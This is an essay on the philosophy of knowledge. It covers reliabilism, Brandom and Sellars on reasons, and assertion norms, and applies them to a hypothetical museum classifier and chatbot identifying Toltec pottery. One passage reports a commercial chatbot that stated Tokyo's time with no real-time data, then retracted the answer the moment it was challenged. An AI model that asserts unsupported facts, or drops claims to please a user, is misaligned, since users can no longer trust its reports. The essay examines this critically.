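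These two proposals may well give different figures for the visitor's fragment. If asked how the machine reached its answer, people in the gallery will probably say that it looked at the photograph, and that description gives 96%. If soot affects the classifier's processing in a lawlike way, Lyons's rule gives something closer to 60%. Builders who can't follow the processing would have to infer which conditions matter from the classifier's mistakes, and 20 mistakes are little evidence.

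Zalabardo (2017) gives a different answer in *Inferentialism and knowledge*. He is replying to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who raised the problem with an example. A man looks at the only real barn in a county with 999 convincing fake barn fronts. Judged by the county, he is bad at recognizing barns. But the rest of the state has only real barns, the rest of the country has mostly fakes, and the world as a whole has mostly real ones. Brandom thinks the facts don't determine which area we should use to judge him.

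Zalabardo replies that we should count every fake, but give each one a weight according to how likely the man was to be standing in front of it. Nearby fakes then count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing. He measures how well a belief tracks the truth with a ratio:

$$\frac{P(S \text{ believes } p \mid p \text{ is true})}{P(S \text{ believes } p \mid p \text{ is false})}$$

If we treat the classifier's output as a belief, we can calculate the ratio for it. The classifier labeled every Toltec piece correctly, so the numerator is 1. It also labeled 20 of the 800 other pieces "Toltec", so the denominator is 0.025 and the ratio is 40. But if we count only blackened pieces, it mislabeled 20 of the 40 that weren't Toltec, and the ratio falls to 2. On Zalabardo's principle, the right figure depends on which other fragments the visitor might easily have photographed. It is close to 2 if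 the visitor is looking at a case of finds from a burnt house, and much nearer to 40 if the case is mixed and the blackened piece is unusual.

That answer is principled, but it implies that moving the fragment to another case can change whether the classifier knows what it is. People who already accept that fake barns down the road can prevent a man from knowing that he sees a real one may not object. Goldman has argued more recently that we don't need to name the process. Someone who watches a friend sink 80% of her basketball shots can rightly call her technique reliable without being able to describe it. This seems right about the friend in general, but it doesn't help the visitor, who wants to know about one unusual fragment. PhilArchive's overview of the topic leaves open whether any published answer is satisfactory.

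### The pottery expert and the chicken-sexers

If some version of reliabilism can survive this problem, its best evidence is people who seem to know without having reasons. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom imagines an expert who has learned over many years to tell Toltec from Aztec fragments by looking at them, though she can't name any feature that distinguishes them. She distrusts her eye and reports a result to colleagues only after confirming it with a microscope and chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right, so when the tests confirm that a piece is Toltec, they say she knew it all along. Brandom finds this reasonable, though he thinks such cases have to be exceptions.

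However, she is an odd example of knowledge without reasons. Her files contain years of test results, and comparing them with her first impressions would give her an excellent reason to trust her eye, but she has never done so. She has no reason at all of the other kind, which would be something about the fragment itself that makes it Toltec.

Brandom's other example is supposed to be real. He has heard that people who sort newly hatched chicks for the egg industry can tell males from females without any idea how they do it. They are even said to believe that they go by sight when they really go by smell.

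Biederman and Shiffrar, however, interviewed and observed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). They asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs of chicks' genital openings. He circled a bump the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. The researchers saw that the bead bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females, and Carlson agreed when they drew the shapes for him. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

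The researchers then showed the photographs to 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks, who sorted 60.5% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shapes to look for, and scored 84% when they retook the test. The others retook it without the sheet and did slightly worse than before. The instructed beginners also came to make similar mistakes to professionals. Across the 18 photographs, the correlation between their scores and those of five professional sexers rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match.

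Since photographs don't smell, the beginners' success shows that sight is enough for much of the task. It doesn't rule out a role for smell with live birds, where the professionals said their best accuracy was over 99%. They scored only 72% on the photographs, or 84.1% after adjustment for how common each type is. The photographs came from articles about the variety of types and included many rare ones. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that sexers do better with a live chick because they can squeeze it gently and watch the bead change shape. Nothing in their study supports the story about smell. The professionals' scores also illustrate the generality problem, since 99% and 72% are both figures for how accurately the same people tell male chicks from female ones.

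Most sexers, then, can say roughly what they go by, though not always for a particular bird. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." It isn't entirely clear how sexers learn the skill. Horsey writes that instructors point out the telling features to trainees, but none of Biederman and Shiffrar's professionals remembered seeing even a simple diagram. They had learned by sorting live chicks and having experts check the results.

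Those checks gave the sexers another kind of reason. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right less than about 97.2% of the time would have lost money by working. A professional who couldn't say why a chick was male could still cite her payslips as evidence that she was hardly ever wrong. She therefore had more than bare reliability, and her position resembles that of a chatbot whose builders have told it about the classifier's 960 correct answers.

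Horsey thinks these experts are not special. Few people can say how they recognize a chair or a tiger, and people are often mistaken about how they read. Skilled readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance. Yet when experimenters asked people whether a word on a screen named a flower, they often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have turned the letters into sounds without noticing. If knowing what an object is required being able to state a reason, much ordinary knowledge would fail to qualify, along with the chicken-sexer's.

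Horsey also describes how such skills fail. Birdwatchers learn to identify a distant bird by its general look, which they call its "jizz", but they usually want confirmation. A crowd once gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognized. When it came close, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

### Blindsight and the nervous examinee

Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain have blindsight. They report seeing nothing in part of their field of vision, but when an experimenter makes them guess what is there, they guess right far more often than chance would predict. They don't believe their guesses, which is a reason to deny that they know. Philosophers have therefore imagined a patient with "super blindsight", who still has no visual experience but to whom the right answer comes unprompted and with full conviction. If he has never checked his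 answers, he has no track record to cite either. He has only a true belief from a reliable process, which makes him a purer case than any of the experts above.

Albert, the examinee in Radford's example, is the opposite case, because he remembers the right date but thinks he is guessing. Goldman's theory can't count this as knowledge unless Albert in some sense believes the answer, because reliable processes, in Goldman's sense, produce beliefs. Someone who thinks that both Albert and the super blindsight patient know has to hold that knowledge needs neither reasons nor conviction. On that view, the knower has to contribute very little beyond reaching the correct answer in an appropriate way.

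### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour thought this was too little. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), he described Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power or his having it. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or experience. BonJour argued that it is irrational for Norman to keep this belief, whether or not he thinks he is clairvoyant. If he thinks he is, he has no reason to think so. If he doesn't, he has no idea how he could have found out where the President is, and he ought to treat the belief as a hunch and drop it. The belief is therefore unjustified, and Norman doesn't know where the President is.

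In an example from Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), a surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer and computer in the head of a Mr. Truetemp. The device then gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He is a little puzzled by how often he thinks about the temperature, but he never checks a thermometer. He accepts that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer thinks that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that the information is correct. Whether Truetemp is being reasonable matters less to Lehrer's objection.

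Norman and Truetemp meet every condition for knowledge in the simplest form of reliabilism. If they don't know, the theory lacks a condition, which BonJour and Lehrer think is the believer's own grasp of why the belief is likely to be true. But that condition would also make it doubtful that animals and small children have knowledge, or that the person who has forgotten where she read about Lincoln still knows what she read. Reliabilists have therefore looked for a different explanation of why Norman and Truetemp don't know.

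One possible explanation is that they ignore evidence they already have. Goldman considered a man, Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are inventions. Jones has every reason to trust them, but he goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. Goldman agreed that these beliefs aren't justified, although memory is reliable. He therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief if he had used it. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought about what his parents said. In 1986 Goldman briefly suggested that Norman fails in a similar way. An adult who thought about it would presumably realize that people don't learn where the President is from a thought that simply occurs to them.

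This reply has to change BonJour's story, in which Norman has no evidence either way. It also works less well for Truetemp than it first appears to. He could have looked at a thermometer, but the available processes Goldman has in mind include only recalling and assessing the evidence one has, not gathering new evidence. The condition does give an attractive result for the pottery expert. If she properly assessed the evidence in her files, she would trust her first impressions more, so her distrust of them does not count against her.

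Lyons, whose answer to the generality problem appeared above, thinks a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and inborn constraints, as eyesight does. Readers naturally assume that Norman's power arrived suddenly, perhaps from radioactive waste or a neurosurgeon's prank. Truetemp's came from a surgeon, while the chicken-sexer developed his skill through thousands of corrected attempts.

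Lyons's condition explains why the experts seem so different from Norman, and it implies that he would have been justified if his clairvoyance had developed in childhood alongside his sight. Many people may accept that, but it is harder to see why history should matter so much if two people are now equally reliable and equally unable to explain themselves. Corrected examples also shaped the classifier, so its history is more like the sexer's than Truetemp's. But the condition is about which beliefs are justified, so it can't establish that the classifier has a belief.

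A third reply explains people's verdict on Norman without conceding that it is correct. Goldman later proposed that people carry a mental list of processes they have found reliable and another of those they have found unreliable, and judge a belief by which list its source is on. Clairvoyance sounds like it belongs on the second list, even when people are told that Norman's works perfectly. This may well be how people judge, but if so, their verdict on Norman is a poor guide to whether reliability is enough. The proposal also suggests that people's verdicts on an unfamiliar machine will depend on which familiar thing it reminds them of.

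Ernest Sosa's solution is to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares belief to archery. A shot can hit the target because of the archer's skill or because two gusts of wind happened to cancel out. A belief is "animal knowledge" when it is true because of the believer's competence. "Reflective knowledge" also requires the believer to competently grasp that the belief is true because of that competence. The pottery expert who distrusts her eye has animal knowledge that the piece is Toltec but lacks reflective knowledge. The chicken-sexer with the payslips may have both, even about the bird with "nothing there", because she can grasp that she is competent without being able to say what she saw.

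The division lets both sides be right about the expert, but it doesn't settle the dispute about Truetemp. That depends on whether a true thought from a hidden implant is due to *his* competence or only to the surgeon's. If the implant counts as part of him, he has animal knowledge, and Lehrer can object only that he lacks the better, reflective kind. Otherwise, he has neither kind. The same question arises for the museum's chatbot, which reports the answer of a classifier that somebody plugged into it.

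### What ordinary speakers say

Philosophers usually present it as obvious that Norman and Truetemp don't know. Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested this in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). American students read that a falling rock had rewired Charles's brain so that he was always right about the temperature. He was unaware of the change and had no other reason for his belief that it was 71 degrees. The students had to choose whether he "really knows" this or "only believes" it. Among students of Western background, 32% chose "really knows", compared with 12% of students of East Asian background. Most students in both groups agreed with Lehrer, but his verdict was not obvious to many of the Western students.

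The difference between the groups received much attention but has not held up well. The East Asian group was small, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost (2015) did not find the difference when he repeated the study with new participants.

In *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg (2008) tested whether what students read beforehand changed how strongly they agreed that Charles knows. Students agreed more after reading about someone who forms a belief based on a coin toss, and less after reading about someone who learns a fact from a good scientific journal. Jennifer Wright (2010) found a similar effect, but people's verdicts on clear cases stayed the same, and they felt more confident about those cases. Adrian Ziółkowski (2021) tried and failed to replicate the 2008 results, so it is uncertain how easily verdicts on Truetemp shift. People disagree about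 him whether or not the order of the cases affects their verdicts.

Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel tested cases like Radford's in *Knowing That P without Believing That P* (2013). In one story, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and has recited the date of Queen Elizabeth's death to a friend. When she reaches the question, she panics, decides that she will have to guess, and writes the correct year. In one group of participants, 87% said that Kate knew the date, while only 37% of another group said that she believed it. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer (2013) replied that the question about belief made people think of what was going through Kate's mind at that moment. When they asked in a way that brought out stored belief, most participants said that she had this belief.

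These results are most directly relevant to claims about how people ordinarily use "know". If a philosopher argues that nobody would say Truetemp knows, a survey can show that some people do. Kate's case likewise makes it hard to maintain that competent speakers never say "know" of someone who lacks confidence, which matters for deciding whether such uses are literal.

But people can give the same survey answer for different reasons. A student who ticks "only believes" may think that Charles lacks knowledge, or that he isn't entitled to state the temperature. Asking students to choose between "really knows" and "only believes" also encourages a stricter standard than simply asking whether Charles knows. And a majority can be wrong about a case, especially one as strange as Truetemp's, where people have to imagine a reliable source while ignoring everything that would normally make them doubt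 it.

Answers about Kate also do not carry over to machines, because she, like Albert, already has beliefs about many other things. Even if every museum visitor agreed that the classifier knew the blackened fragment was Toltec, their agreement would not establish whether the classifier has any beliefs, or which of the four percentages measures its reliability.

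## Whether a knower must be able to give reasons

The pottery expert has no reason to offer for calling a fragment Toltec, and a chicken-sexer may have none for calling a particular bird male. But both can give reasons for other things, such as why they brought an umbrella or why they doubt a rumor. A thermostat can't give a reason for anything. Some philosophers think that a system must be able to give reasons for at least some things to have any knowledge, which would rule out a thermostat however reliable it is.

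### Reasons for each thing known, or reasons in general

The idea owes most to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (Sellars, 1956), an extract from his essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, discusses what makes a simple report such as "This is green" an expression of knowledge. His best-known claim, in section 36 of the essay, is that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than to describe it. On this view, saying that Jones knows something is more like saying that he owns his house than saying that he is tall, because ownership is a status that depends partly on what Jones could produce if somebody disputed it.

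Sellars rejects what he calls the "thermometer view", on which Jones's report expresses knowledge if he tends to say "This is green" when, and only when, he is looking at something green in normal conditions. Sellars agrees that this tendency gives the report some authority, because a listener can infer from it that something green is there. But he thinks Jones must also recognize this authority. Jones has to know both that his saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things and which conditions are normal for judging colors.

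This seems to lead to a regress. Jones can find out that his reports are reliable only by checking them against green things, and to do that he would already have to know which things are green. Sellars replies that the early checks did not have to count as knowledge at the time. Jones said "green" at the right moments out of habit as a child, and as an adult he remembers doing so and can cite those occasions as evidence. Few adults remember such occasions, but most could point out that other people rarely correct them about colors.

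Sellars therefore holds a strong version of the requirement, on which a person knows something only if she can give a reason for it. The reason can be about herself rather than the thing she is judging. A chicken-sexer who cites his payslips as a reason to trust his judgment meets this requirement even when he can't say what he saw. The pottery expert doesn't meet it, because she has never checked how often her judgments by eye are right.

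On a weaker version, a knower must be able to give and ask for reasons in general, but she can know particular things without having reasons for them. Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, defends this version and calls Sellars's demand excessive. He thinks that if someone can make claims at all, her reliability about a subject can entitle her to her claims about it, even if she has no idea that she is reliable.

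### Brandom's argument

Brandom grants reliabilists their best examples and then denies that those examples show what reliabilists want them to show. His argument, which draws on *Articulating Reasons* as well as the 1995 paper, goes roughly like this:

1. A person can know something without being able to give a reason for it. The pottery expert knows that a piece is Toltec when her trained eye leads her to the right answer.
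2. Not everyone could be in her position about everything. To regard her as reliable is to treat her belief that a piece is Toltec as a reason for thinking that it is. People who never gave or asked for reasons couldn't do this, so they would have no concept of reliability.
3. To believe something, one has to understand it, and that includes being able to tell some of what follows from it and some of what would be evidence for it.
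4. A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things can't tell any of this, and neither can a thermometer whose needle drops when the room gets colder.
5. So the parrot and the thermometer have no beliefs.
6. Knowledge requires belief, so neither of them knows anything, however reliable it is.

Norman and Truetemp are problems for reliabilism because they have true beliefs that seem to lack something else that knowledge requires. The parrot doesn't even have a belief, so the question of justification doesn't arise.

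Brandom illustrates the third step with two children. A twenty-month-old clearly says, "The house is on fire." If his seven-year-old sister said the same words, she would be making a claim, because she knows that if the house is on fire, the family is in danger and should get out, and that a kitchen full of smoke and flames is evidence of a fire. Her brother knows none of this. He has said the sentence without claiming anything, because he has no idea what he would be committing himself to.

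Suppose the toddler had learned to say the sentence whenever the smoke alarm went off, and at no other time. His parents would be wise to leave the house when he said it, but they would be treating his words as they treat the alarm. On Brandom's view, he still wouldn't believe that the house was on fire. This fits common sense, since few parents would say that he had worked out what was happening.

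Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. The seven-year-old doesn't know what a fire does to an insurance premium, and a three-year-old may grasp that fire is hot without grasping that everyone should leave. Brandom requires only a rough practical mastery of what follows from what, so his argument settles the cases of the thermometer and the sister but doesn't identify the exact point at which a child starts to have beliefs.

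The second step is more open to objection. Even if people who never gave reasons had no concept of reliability, some of them could still be reliable. Zalabardo measures how well a belief tracks the truth by comparing two probabilities, and neither depends on whether anyone has thought about it. At most, the second step shows that such people couldn't *call* one another reliable. But this objection doesn't undermine the case against the parrot, which rests on the later steps.

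The second step does help explain where reasons come in when the knower has none. According to Brandom, someone who says that you know there is a candle in front of you takes you to be committed to that claim and entitled to it, and endorses it herself. If she knows that you are looking into a mirror with no candle behind it, she may still think you are entitled to your claim, but she won't endorse it and so won't say that you know. Your entitlement can come from being good at spotting candles in dark rooms. She must be able to cite this skill even if you can't, because her reason for crediting you is that when you think you see a candle, there probably is one.

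Visitors to the museum can reason in the same way about the classifier, using its score of 960 in 1,000. Its inability to cite that score would not count against it if it had beliefs, but Brandom objects that it has none.

### How common is knowledge without reasons?

Brandom describes cases like the pottery expert's as exceptions in principle. Freedman (2008), in *Traumatic Blocking and Brandom's Oversight*, replies that they are common, using survivors of sexual violence as examples. One is a woman who won't let herself be left alone with her father. She is sure she would be in danger, but she can't say why. Freedman discusses theories on which people lose access to memories of a traumatic event, temporarily or permanently. She adds that survivors who do remember may doubt themselves because the people around them deny that such things happen. Sexual violence is widespread, so Freedman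 concludes that knowledge without reasons is widespread too.

Parts of this are disputable. Researchers disagree about how trauma affects memory, as Freedman acknowledges. A woman who remembers an assault but doubts herself has a reason for her belief, even if she feels unable to use it. To show that the woman in the example knows about her father, we would need to find out how often convictions like hers are right, and figures on how common violence is don't measure that.

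Brandom could in any case accept that there are many such people. Most people might know some things they can't defend, provided that they can defend others, just as most purchases in a town might be on credit, though credit makes sense only where people can also pay. Freedman agrees, saying that nobody could be in the survivor's position with respect to all of her beliefs. She adds that the survivor, unlike a thermometer, may one day recover the memory and defend what she believes.

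Zalabardo finds another gap in the claim that these cases are exceptional. Even if people can usually give some reason for what they believe, the reason may be a bad one. In his example, a man sees his neighbor drinking from a glass and believes, correctly, that it contains water. His only reason is his belief that she never drinks alcohol. In fact she drinks heavily, and this is her first glass of water in years. Because his reason is false, it can't turn his true belief into knowledge. A true reason wouldn't help either if he had got it from reading tea leaves.

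Experts often give reasons for their judgments, but their knowledge may not depend on those reasons. A curator might say that a piece is Toltec because of a curl in the painted border, when the same curl is just as common on Aztec ware. If she can nevertheless identify pieces reliably by eye and knows that this one is Toltec, her stated reason contributes nothing to her knowledge. Most curators could be like her, even if all of them can offer reasons.

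Zalabardo points out that his objection doesn't affect the argument about the parrot, though he has argued elsewhere that belief doesn't depend on reasons either. He also notes that one can consistently accept Brandom's account of belief and a reliabilist account of knowledge. On this combined view, something must be able to reason to have beliefs, but reliability determines which of its true beliefs are knowledge. The view also fits ordinary speech, since people say that the pottery expert knows things but seldom mean it seriously when they say so of a thermometer.

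### Dogs, plovers and knowledge*

If belief requires a grasp of reasons, the dog at the door has no beliefs, and neither does the thermometer. Brandom accepts that animals without language have no beliefs, and he says that people who credit them with knowledge are speaking loosely. He says these animals instead have beliefs*, with an asterisk, and he is willing to call a belief* knowledge* when it is correct and comes from a reliable process. A reliabilist theory is enough to account for knowledge*. But knowledge* shares with real knowledge only what the parrot shares with a person who reports that something is red, which is a reliable tendency to respond differently to different things.

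This technical reading of "knows" groups the dog with the thermometer, though they are very different. Unlike the thermometer, the dog seems to treat one piece of information as ruling out another, since it ignores the sound of a car if its owner is already home. That is at least part of what Brandom asks of a believer. He could answer that the dog's behavior merely fits the inference, and that the dog can't recognize an inference as good or bad. That is probably true, but it is less clear that having a belief requires this ability.

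Hilary Kornblith thinks a knower need not be able to give reasons. According to Stephens in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, Kornblith proposes that knowledge is a natural kind, that we identify it through cognitive ethology, and that reliabilists describe it correctly. A natural kind is a grouping, such as gold, that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. Cognitive ethology is the study of animal minds through behavior, usually in the animals' normal surroundings.

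When a predator approaches its nest, a piping plover moves away dragging a wing as if it were broken, and watches whether the intruder follows. To explain what one plover does on one occasion, a biologist needs only its beliefs and desires, since a bird that mistook a harmless animal for a fox would do the same. But to explain why plovers have survived with this ability, the biologist has to add that they are usually right. Kornblith argues in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002) that this second explanation requires a scientific category of knowledge, and that the category includes both people and plovers.

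Kornblith also doubts that exchanging reasons has any value of its own. A community can argue constantly and end up with worse beliefs than it started with, so if the practice is worth having, it is because it makes people more reliable. Brandom would agree with much of this, since he holds that to criticize a way of justifying beliefs is to say that it is unlikely to lead to truth. He and Kornblith disagree over whether plovers have beliefs. Kornblith has the stronger case because biologists' explanations succeed, unless those explanations would work just as well with beliefs*, in which case it is hard to see what beliefs* lack that beliefs have.

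Ernest Sosa offers a compromise by distinguishing animal from reflective knowledge. On his view, the plover has real knowledge, but people who can assess their own competence can have a better grade of it. Kornblith rejects this too. According to Perrine's *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, his two main complaints are that reflective knowledge isn't superior to animal knowledge and that it isn't a separate kind. Perrine thinks Sosa can answer Kornblith, as do Carter and McKenna in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*.

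None of this makes the classifier a knower, because Kornblith also holds that knowledge requires belief. A plover's information about a fox affects where the plover goes, what it watches and when it stops, but the classifier's output affects nothing else the classifier does.

### Claims that stand until someone challenges them

The strong requirement seems very demanding if people must have their reasons ready at all times. Michael Williams, in *What's So Special about Human Knowledge?* (2015), offers a version that is easier to meet. He thinks justification has a "default and query structure", in which a competent person's claim stands by default and she needs to defend it only when someone raises an appropriate challenge.

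Suppose a curator says that a bowl is Toltec, and a visitor asks how she knows that it isn't a modern fake. If the visitor has no particular reason for doubt, she can reasonably dismiss the question. But if he mentions that the dealer who supplied the bowl has just confessed to selling fakes, she has to show that this bowl is different, have it tested or stop claiming to know. She needed all along to be able to recognize which of these challenges calls for an answer.

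Williams uses this structure to answer Kornblith, who argues that if a belief counts as knowledge only after its owner has reflected on whether its source is reliable, her reflection produces another belief that needs the same check, and so on forever. Williams replies that knowing requires the capacity to respond to appropriate questions, which eventually run out, rather than constant self-monitoring.

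Williams describes adult human knowledge as a kind of authority, which depends on being both reliable enough for the context and responsible. Someone can be responsible without being reliable. If the museum installs new lamps that subtly distort colors, for example, and the curator starts making mistakes about pots, she loses her authority on them even though she has been careful. Williams compares this to strict liability in law, under which people answer for some harms even if they weren't negligent.

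This is a persuasive account of what adults owe one another, but it may not identify a special kind of knowledge. A doctor and a child's brother can both know that the child has a fever, but the doctor has duties that the brother doesn't. Perhaps adults differ from dogs in the same way, by being answerable for what they know. Fred Dretske goes further in separating knowledge from such duties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, he holds that people have a right to believe some things even if they can't perform any sophisticated mental exercise to support them.

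### Informants and sources of information

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asks why people have a concept of knowledge. He starts from the need of any human community to identify people who can tell others the truth about things they can't check for themselves. He suggests that the concept of knowledge developed from the concept of a good informant. Hanson (2010), in *The Epistemological Significance of Reflective Access*, sets Craig's method beside Kornblith's as a way of keeping epistemology from becoming too narrow. Kornblith studies knowledge as biologists might study a species.

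A good informant on a question is likely enough to be right about it, recognizable as such to the inquirer, and available to be asked. She doesn't need to give reasons as long as she has some detectable feature that correlates with being right, such as standing at the top of a tree when the question is what lies beyond the hill. Giving reasons is one way to show that one is a good informant, but a track record is also enough. Craig thinks the concept of knowledge then became less tied to one inquirer's situation because people also want to recommend informants to others, which is why a spy who will never talk can still know the code.

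Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. An informant tells people things, while a source is something from which they can work things out. The rings in a stump are a source of information about the tree's age. A person can be either. If a man comes in and says it is raining, he is an informant, but if he says nothing and his coat is dripping, he is only a source. Informants have an advantage because they can understand why someone is asking. A man who hears that you are about to hang out washing may mention that the rain is supposed to stop by noon.

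A thermometer is a source of information, even though its makers designed it to be read. So is the museum's classifier, which produces the same word for a curious child and for a dealer about to spend a lot of money. The chatbot is harder to categorize because it takes questions and, if it has the test results, might warn the dealer that the classifier often mislabels blackened fragments, as an informant would. But Craig has in mind people who treat one another as partners with a shared purpose, and a program can produce the warning without caring whether the dealer loses his money.

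Craig's account doesn't settle whether that matters. There is little reason to withhold the concept from a dependable machine if its point is to mark where people can safely get answers, but dependability is not enough if the point is to mark whom they can ask. Since the account is about the origin of the concept, one could also say that people have always had other words for good sources, such as "accurate", and that these describe the classifier well.

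### Discussing pots in general and defending one answer

Suppose the museum installs a more capable chatbot, and it passes on the classifier's output, "Toltec," for a visitor's fragment. The chatbot can explain that if the piece is Toltec, it isn't Aztec and probably dates from before the Aztecs came to power. It can also explain that the layer where archaeologists found the piece would be evidence, as would a laboratory date for when the clay was fired. But it has no information about where this fragment came from or how well the classifier did in tests, so if the visitor asks why this piece is Toltec, it can't give a reason.

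By Sellars's standard, the chatbot doesn't know. Its builders could help by giving it the test results, since Sellars accepts a reason about the source, but the chatbot would also have to understand the results as a reason. Brandom says that the pottery expert knows, even though she is no better at defending her answer than the chatbot is at defending this one. So a sceptic who uses Brandom's argument to exclude the thermometer can't then dismiss the chatbot because it has no reason for saying "Toltec". The sceptic has to argue that the chatbot doesn't grasp what it is talking about.

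She may be able to. Brandom requires the practical ability to tell what follows from a claim, which is more than the ability to write a good paragraph about dating pottery. Suppose the visitor reports that a laboratory has dated the firing to about 1450, long after the Toltecs had lost their power. A system that grasps its own answer should withdraw "Toltec" or question the date. If it keeps asserting both, its general remarks about evidence don't affect what it says about this piece. Withdrawing "Toltec" just as readily when told that it was raining would be an equally strong sign that the system doesn't grasp its answer. People fail tests like these too, so a few failures would prove little. Researchers also disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all.

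The museum's system also differs from the expert in how its abilities are connected. The expert both recognizes the pot and reasons about it, so once she thinks a piece is Toltec, she can wonder what it was doing in an Aztec house. In the museum's system, the classifier has the tested link to pots, and the chatbot has whatever grasp of reasons there is. If the chatbot draws conclusions from the classifier's output, the whole system has something like the expert's combination of abilities. If it only inserts the classifier's word into a ready-made sentence, its skill at discussing pottery makes no difference to this answer.

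## What saying "I know" commits a speaker to

Even if the museum's system knows that the visitor's fragment is Toltec, the chatbot may not be entitled to say "I know this piece is Toltec." A speaker can also be entitled to say "I know" without knowing. A traveler who has read the timetable on the platform is entitled to say "I know the train leaves at six," even if the railway printed the wrong time and he therefore doesn't know it. So an account of what makes "I know" true does not by itself explain who is entitled to say it.

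### Giving one's word

In his essay *Other Minds* (1946), J. L. Austin compared "I know" to "I promise". Someone who says "I promise to come" instead of "I fully intend to come" binds himself as well as telling you his plans, so you can rely on him in a new way. Austin thought that "I know" goes beyond "I'm quite sure" in the same way, because the speaker gives others her word and, with it, her authority for repeating the claim. He also noticed that we ask "Why do you believe that?" but "How do you know?" When we ask how a speaker knows, we are asking her to show that she is in a position to vouch for what she said.

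A chatbot that prints "I know" under every photograph is troubling because the words encourage visitors to stop checking, whatever is going on inside the program.

As an account of knowledge, though, the comparison is incomplete, because it describes only the act of saying "I know". Nobody gives their word by asking "Does Maria know?" or by saying "If Maria knew that the shop was shut, she would have gone home." Yet "know" must mean the same in these sentences as in "I know", or we couldn't reason from one to the other. Maria can also know that the shop is shut without telling anyone. And saying "I know" doesn't make the speaker know something in the way that saying "I promise" makes a promise.

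Austin anticipated a version of this last objection. When a claim turns out to be false, we say that the speaker didn't know, but a man who breaks his promise did still promise. Austin replied that the speaker did *say* he knew, and that we hold this against him when he lets us down. This explains why we blame the speaker, but not what would have made his sentence true.

### Two accounts of assertion

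People also vouch for things without using the word "know". A curator who says flatly "This piece is Toltec" has asserted it, meaning she has put it forward as true. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that the one rule governing assertion is that a speaker must assert p only if she knows p.

His evidence comes from ordinary conversation. We can ask "How do you know?" even when the speaker never claimed to know. "The shop is shut, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Suppose a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and the organizers have drawn the winner but not announced it. If you told her "Your ticket has lost," you would almost certainly be right, but she could fairly object that you don't know that.

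The lottery shows that a high chance of being right isn't enough for knowledge, but it doesn't show that the classifier lacks knowledge. The classifier makes 40 mistakes in 1,000, while you have only a one-in-a-million chance of error when you say your ticket will lose. But you would have said that even if the ticket had won, whereas the classifier usually gives a different answer when the pot is different.

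A traveler who makes a false claim because his timetable is wrong breaks the rule that speakers should assert only what they know. Williamson replies that the traveler has an excellent excuse, like a driver who speeds because of a faulty speedometer. Critics think the traveler did nothing wrong, because a speaker needs only a justified belief.

On a rival view, asserting something means taking on a commitment. Williams and Bayne (2024) write in *Chatting with Bots* that hearers then expect the speaker to defend her claim against reasonable challenges, explain her reasons, avoid contradicting herself a moment later, and retract the claim if it proves unsupported. Löhr adds, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, that she owes this to particular people. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sundays and you make a wasted trip, I owe an apology to you but not to everyone else.

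One can believe both that speakers should assert only what they know and that they must answer for what they assert. The dispute is over which of these makes an utterance an assertion, and it matters for a reliable system that can't defend its answers. Suppose a chatbot passes on "This piece is Toltec" but can't give a reason when a visitor asks for one. By Williamson's rule, if the system knows that the piece is Toltec, the assertion was proper, and the silence afterwards doesn't change that. On the commitment view, the chatbot took on a responsibility to defend the claim and has failed to meet it.

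The chatbot can still withdraw the claim, but the withdrawal means little if it comes at the first sign of displeasure. *The Polite Liar* describes a commercial chatbot that stated the exact time in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, it apologized and said that it should not have given a time. The retraction was correct, but the chatbot had no more evidence when it gave the time than when it apologized. Someone who stands behind a claim has reasons to weigh against a challenge, and withdraws the claim when the challenge is stronger.

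### Knowing that one knows

Williamson's rule is more demanding when the chatbot prints "I know this piece is Toltec", because the thing asserted is now that the system knows. To assert this properly, the system must know that it knows. According to a principle that philosophers call KK, this adds nothing, because whoever knows something also knows that they know it. With K for "S knows that", the principle is

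$$Kp \rightarrow KKp$$

Taken literally, KK is false of any animal that has knowledge but no concept of knowledge, so its defenders usually restrict it to people who have the concept and consider the question. The restricted version is tempting because it sounds odd to say "It's Toltec, but I have no idea whether I know that."

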